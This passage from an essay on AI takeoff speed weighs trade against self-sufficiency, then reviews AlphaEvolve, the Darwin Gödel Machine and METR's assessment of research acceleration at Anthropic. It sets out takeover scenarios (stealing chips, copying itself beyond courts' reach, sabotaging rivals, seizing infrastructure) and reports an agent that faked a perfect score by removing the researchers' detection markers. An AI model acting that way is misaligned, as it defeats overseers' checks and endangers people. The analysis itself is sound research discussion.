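But trade doesn't guarantee that the two sides will grow at similar rates. Both gain from an exchange, but one may gain more or reinvest more of what it gains. Hall assumed that an AI would reinvest about 10% of its resources in improving itself, a thousand times the share he thought society spent on improving AI. An AI that kept this up could outgrow its trading partners while still buying from them.

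The same reasoning applies to countries. Tomasik suggests that a country with superintelligence might outcompete the rest of the world economically and so not need military power. Other countries could get richer by trading with it while their share of the world economy shrank. They could slow that decline by refusing to sell it essential inputs such as chips, but they would give up some of their own gains from trade.

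### Hall's upper bound

Hall also imagined a much faster case than the accountant's. The 30,000 researchers build an AI that can do their jobs, then make 30,000 copies of it and resign. The money that paid their salaries now pays for commercial servers to run the copies. As computing gets cheaper, the same money pays for more minds, and the AIs' research makes their software more efficient at about the same rate.

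According to Hall's essay, these AIs would do the work of about 5 billion people after ten years. That figure requires hardware and software each to double about every fourteen months. If each doubled every eighteen months, the AIs would do the work of about 310 million people, still more than ten thousand times the original workforce.

Hall called his growth rate an upper bound and gave good reasons to expect slower growth. Most technologies follow an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling out. Sustaining exponential growth usually takes new paradigms, which take time to find. The slowest part of a process also limits the whole. If half the time in a research project goes to programming and half to waiting for new chips, instant programming would only halve the project's length.

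But Hall's assumptions don't support the bound. He calculated each researcher's contribution by dividing the field's progress by its size, which implies that ten times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast. In the 30,000-copy example, the workforce grows more than 100,000-fold, but the pace of software progress stays the same. If that pace rose in proportion to the workforce, and hardware kept improving at Hall's original rate, the workforce would become infinite after about fourteen months.

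That is impossible, so there must be diminishing returns to adding researchers. But the bound holds only if those diminishing returns are strong enough to cancel out the effect of all the extra minds, and Hall gave no evidence that they are. If they are weaker, the AIs' growth would keep accelerating for a while. These AIs also trade throughout, since they rent their servers, so an AI project does not have to be self-sufficient to grow very fast.

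### Hanson and Yudkowsky on self-sufficiency

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated similar questions in blog posts in late 2008. Hanson considered a hard takeoff very unlikely, while Yudkowsky thought it a realistic possibility. The book of their posts starts with Hanson's "Fund UberTool?", about a hypothetical company whose tools would improve one another until it outgrew everyone else. In another post, which Tomasik quotes, Hanson argued that a project would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small project.

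In a comment under Hall's essay, Yudkowsky directed readers to the debate and wrote that people often disagree about which processes are "strongly recursive". This disagreement matters in cases such as chipmaking. The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* reports the technologist Ramez Naam's argument that companies such as Intel are already self-improving superintelligences. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, and the result has been Moore's law, a soft takeoff.

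But Intel's engineers, like scientists with better instruments, don't think faster when its chips get faster. If AIs ran on chips they designed, each improvement would speed up their thinking and shorten the time to the next one, as long as design work was what limited their progress. Naam also argues that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to build, which applies to these AIs too.

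Hanson's objection also depends on how the AI acquires its skills. A small project can't easily do original work in hundreds of fields, but it may be able to learn much of what it needs from published research. Even if that research were free, the project would not be self-sufficient, because it would still depend on the rest of the world for new results and physical goods.

### Taking instead of trading

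Comparative advantage only covers the choice between buying and making, but an AI might also steal. In the chip example, the AI works for two hours to buy each chip. If it could steal one for the equivalent of an hour's work, including the risk of being caught, stealing would be better for it than buying or making, even though it would still gain from trade.

Hall only briefly mentioned the possibility of an AI running on stolen computers. He doubted that such an AI could spend more than 10% of its resources on basic research. Even if he was right, that is the same share he allowed an honest AI, so his estimate doesn't put an AI that steals at a disadvantage.

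A better reason for an AI to trade rather than steal is that theft gets it only what already exists. Next year's chips depend on factories, suppliers and engineers that keep working, and an AI that wrecks the economy would lose that supply. But it has less to lose once it can run the factories itself or force others to run them. People who trade also rely on courts and police to punish theft, and these may not deter an AI that can copy itself beyond their reach.

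Tomasik thinks an AI might gain power through trade. He asks why it would behave differently from ambitious people, who usually go to Wall Street or Silicon Valley instead of working alone on a plan to take over the world. He doubts that it would find a winning strategy that no human has thought of. He takes its ability to spread copies of itself over the internet more seriously, and a good way to do that is to become a useful product that many people want to install.

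The AI here follows Hall's advice to specialise and sell, but the outcome is much less reassuring. Once its copies were running everywhere, the AI might sabotage competing AI projects, break into other computers or persuade people to give it access to critical systems. Tomasik finds this more plausible than a rapidly self-improving superintelligence. He thinks even a human-level AI might be able to take control of human infrastructure this way. If he is right, evidence for a slow takeoff does not by itself show that people will stay in control.

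The AI researcher Ben Goertzel agrees that a new human-level AI should start by making money, according to The Daily Omnivore. Companies and governments might then spread its software through society, or the AI might buy out a country and use it as a base for improving its algorithms. Goertzel doubts that an AI could go from human to superhuman level in five minutes, but he thinks about five years is reasonable and calls this a "semihard takeoff". Five years is slow enough for a soft takeoff, but in Goertzel's scenario a single AI might still gain the resources of a whole country.

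## AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Hall could only guess how much an AI would gain by working on itself and how much by buying what others make. AI companies now both use their models to help build the next ones and buy chips, electricity and computing time from other firms. Two research systems from 2025 show the division between the two most clearly, because their builders published what each system could change.

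### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores it. Google's language model Gemini proposes changes to the code, AlphaEvolve scores the changed versions, and the better ones become the starting point for more changes. AM worked in a similar way, but its random changes rarely helped once the code grew long. Gemini's changes are much better because it has learned from a large amount of code written by people.

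DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on some of the code behind its own AI. It sped up one kernel, a piece of low-level code that multiplies matrices while Gemini trains, by an average of 23%. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of their computing capacity.

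Gemini helped to train Gemini, but the effect was small. If AlphaEvolve found another 1% speedup every month, training would be about 13% faster after a year. In its paper, DeepMind called the gains moderate and estimated that they take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve could not alter the Gemini models it ran on. It had slightly more influence on hardware. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, but engineers had to check the change and wait for a future chip to include it. People also chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs. Google designs its own chips and owns data centres, so it makes more of its own inputs than most AI developers, but it still pays outside manufacturers to produce the chips.

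### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Later that month, Jenny Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code. They named it after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs can almost never be found, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

The system improves a coding agent, the software that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive and shows it the record of a task it failed. The agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests the result on programming problems. New agents that still work join the archive even if they score worse than their parents, and some of the best agents descended from mediocre ones. This is one way around the local maximum that Hall worried about.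 It also helps with Eurisko's problem of breaking whenever it rewrote its control loop, because the system discards broken agents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to write several solutions and choose between them.

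The language model inside the agent never changed. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot, so the system's most important part came from other companies. They also kept the tests and the procedure for choosing parent agents fixed. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. It makes little sense to divide the final 50% score between the model and the agent's changes to itself, since the agent would score nothing without the model. Those changes added 30 points on a coding test, but nobody measured whether they helped anyone build a better model.

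The system also cheated when Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the false claims. Lenat had the same problem with Eurisko, in which one heuristic credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

### METR at Anthropic

Measuring overall gains requires looking at a whole company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR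 did not try out the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

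The interval is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure: the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

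METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. For now, most of the acceleration comes from people working faster with AI, which falls some way short of an AI improving itself.

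### Redacted evidence

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. This secrecy weakens Hall's trade argument because Anthropic sells access to its models but keeps its methods for making them secret.

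METR could disclose that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them, so the assessment is more credible than a company's word. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lists the reasons for the 80% figure among the redacted material, and that figure matters most for the question of how much AI itself contributes.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

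The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled.

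This fits the public data well, and METR partly agrees with it about late 2025. The disagreement is over what keeps the pace high now. A new training method and AI assistance could each produce the same trend in public scores, so those scores can't settle the disagreement.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute for experiments as well as for training. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the extra experiment compute is counted.

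He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, 45% of the proportional gain comes from compute. The argument depends on how much experimental compute Anthropic added. Compute's share of the credit is also open to dispute, because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra compute if AI had not produced more ideas to test.

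### From faster researchers to faster progress

Like AlphaEvolve's kernel, Anthropic's researchers are one component of a larger process. In informal Slack polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and even if the figure is right, the company's models could be improving only twice as fast.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, shows how the two figures might fit together. Overall capability depends on training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and she assumes a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments does not speed up, algorithmic progress grows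 with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which raises her estimate to about ten.

That is close to the staff's figure of twelve but does not confirm it. If experimental compute had also tripled, tripling labour would have been enough to triple algorithmic progress, and there would be no ninefold speed-up.

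*My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, research labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

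In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

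In early November, Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it might soon meet the threshold. In the amended S-1 of November 10, it said it had. Anthropic said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", so the judgement is partly a forecast. The threshold still applies because the policy counts expectations as well as observations, but the filing is weaker evidence than it first appears that AI has already doubled the pace.

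### Whether the loop speeds up

AI taking over part of the research can raise the pace once without starting a runaway process. What matters for takeoff is whether the pace keeps rising. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) capture this in a growth model that reduces to

dy/dt = y^(1−β)

Here y is the level of AI technology, t is time, and β measures the diminishing returns that remain after counting the extra research a better AI does. Dividing by y gives a growth rate of y^(−β). If β is positive, growth slows as y rises, and if β is negative, it speeds up. Starting from y = 1, the model gives these doubling times:

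| | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y at time t | (1 + t/2)² | e^t | (1 − t/2)^(−2) |
| From 1 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| From 2 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| From 4 to 8 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| From 8 to 16 | 2.34 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

With β = −0.5, the doublings get so short that infinitely many fit before t = 2. Something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, has to slow growth before then, as with Hall's 30,000 copied researchers. With β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, but y still grows without limit. Hall's universality is therefore compatible with all three columns, but only the last column looks like an explosion.

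Whether an AI can buy more inputs, such as compute, can determine which column applies. Suppose research labour grows in proportion to y and Greenblatt's equation is right. If compute stays fixed, research effort grows as y^0.55. Suppose also, for illustration, that further improvements get harder in proportion to y^0.8. The growth rate is then proportional to y^(−0.25), so β is 0.25 and progress slows. If the AI can instead get more compute in proportion to y, research effort also grows in proportion to y, so β is −0.2 and progress speeds up. An AI limited to a fixed stock of chips is in the slower case, even if it is as capable as one that can get more.

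Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the loop in stages. He now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. He also thinks extra labour speeds up progress more than some economists expected, since Anthropic roughly doubled its rate of progress without being held back by compute. He slightly raises his estimate of how much progress a given research effort produces. He still thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later and that the question "could go either way". Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects it to become two to three times faster once AI does all of AI research.

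Davidson's second revision assumes that labour accelerated but compute did not. If Tadepalli is right about experimental compute, Anthropic avoided the bottleneck partly by buying more compute, and the doubling is weaker evidence of what labour can do alone. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

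### Moonshot and the supply of chips

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, gives some idea of what happens when a developer can't buy what it needs. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and the United States has begun to restrict this. In November 2026, The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

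Specializing according to comparative advantage makes a company dependent on trade. Moonshot concentrates on models and leaves chips to others, which works well as long as no one stops the trade. Its AI may be very good at helping with research, but Moonshot can make only limited use of the resulting ideas without computers to test them on.

The best reply is that Moonshot still expects to make progress, but more slowly. If the interval between releases doubles and each release is as big an advance as before, the pace roughly halves, and the company might recover some of that with Chinese chips or more efficient software. Moonshot is also especially exposed to a cutoff because it rents its chips. A developer that owned a large data centre would keep its existing chips and lose only the new ones. The doubled interval is also a forecast from anonymous sources, made during a dispute over export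 rules in which Moonshot has an obvious interest in access to chips.

### AI without users

A developer can at least stockpile chips. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an isolated AI would also run short of problems to learn from. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks a data centre full of AI researchers could keep raising its scores on its own tests without getting much better at anything else.

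He starts from the claim that models get good at what they can practise. They are good at code because the internet is full of it, whereas for most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. He writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning no public record of the steps companies take to raise money from investors. Learning more from each example wouldn't make a model better at this kind of work, because it has no examples to learn from.

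Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve this, because an AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is any good. He points out that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. (The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores deserve some caution for the same reason.) He also thinks that some information doesn't exist until customers make choices, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. Hall's accountant would therefore gain information as well as money by selling services.

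A possible objection is that the AI only needs to invent a much better way of learning, and could then learn everything else quickly once it left the data centre. Reed replies that the AI would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. I find this the weakest step in the argument, because a developer already has code, mathematics, games and years of user records, and nobody knows whether those are varied enough.

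A better reply is that AI research supplies much of its own feedback. A company can test on its own machines whether a new training method produces a better model. It can still mistake a lucky training run for a real improvement, as the models in Owen and Bye's test did, but larger experiments would catch many such mistakes. AI could therefore get much better at AI research in isolation, even if it stayed poor at running a company. Reed's argument also has little force against Anthropic or OpenAI as they are now, because they can automate their research and keep learning from their huge numbers of customers.
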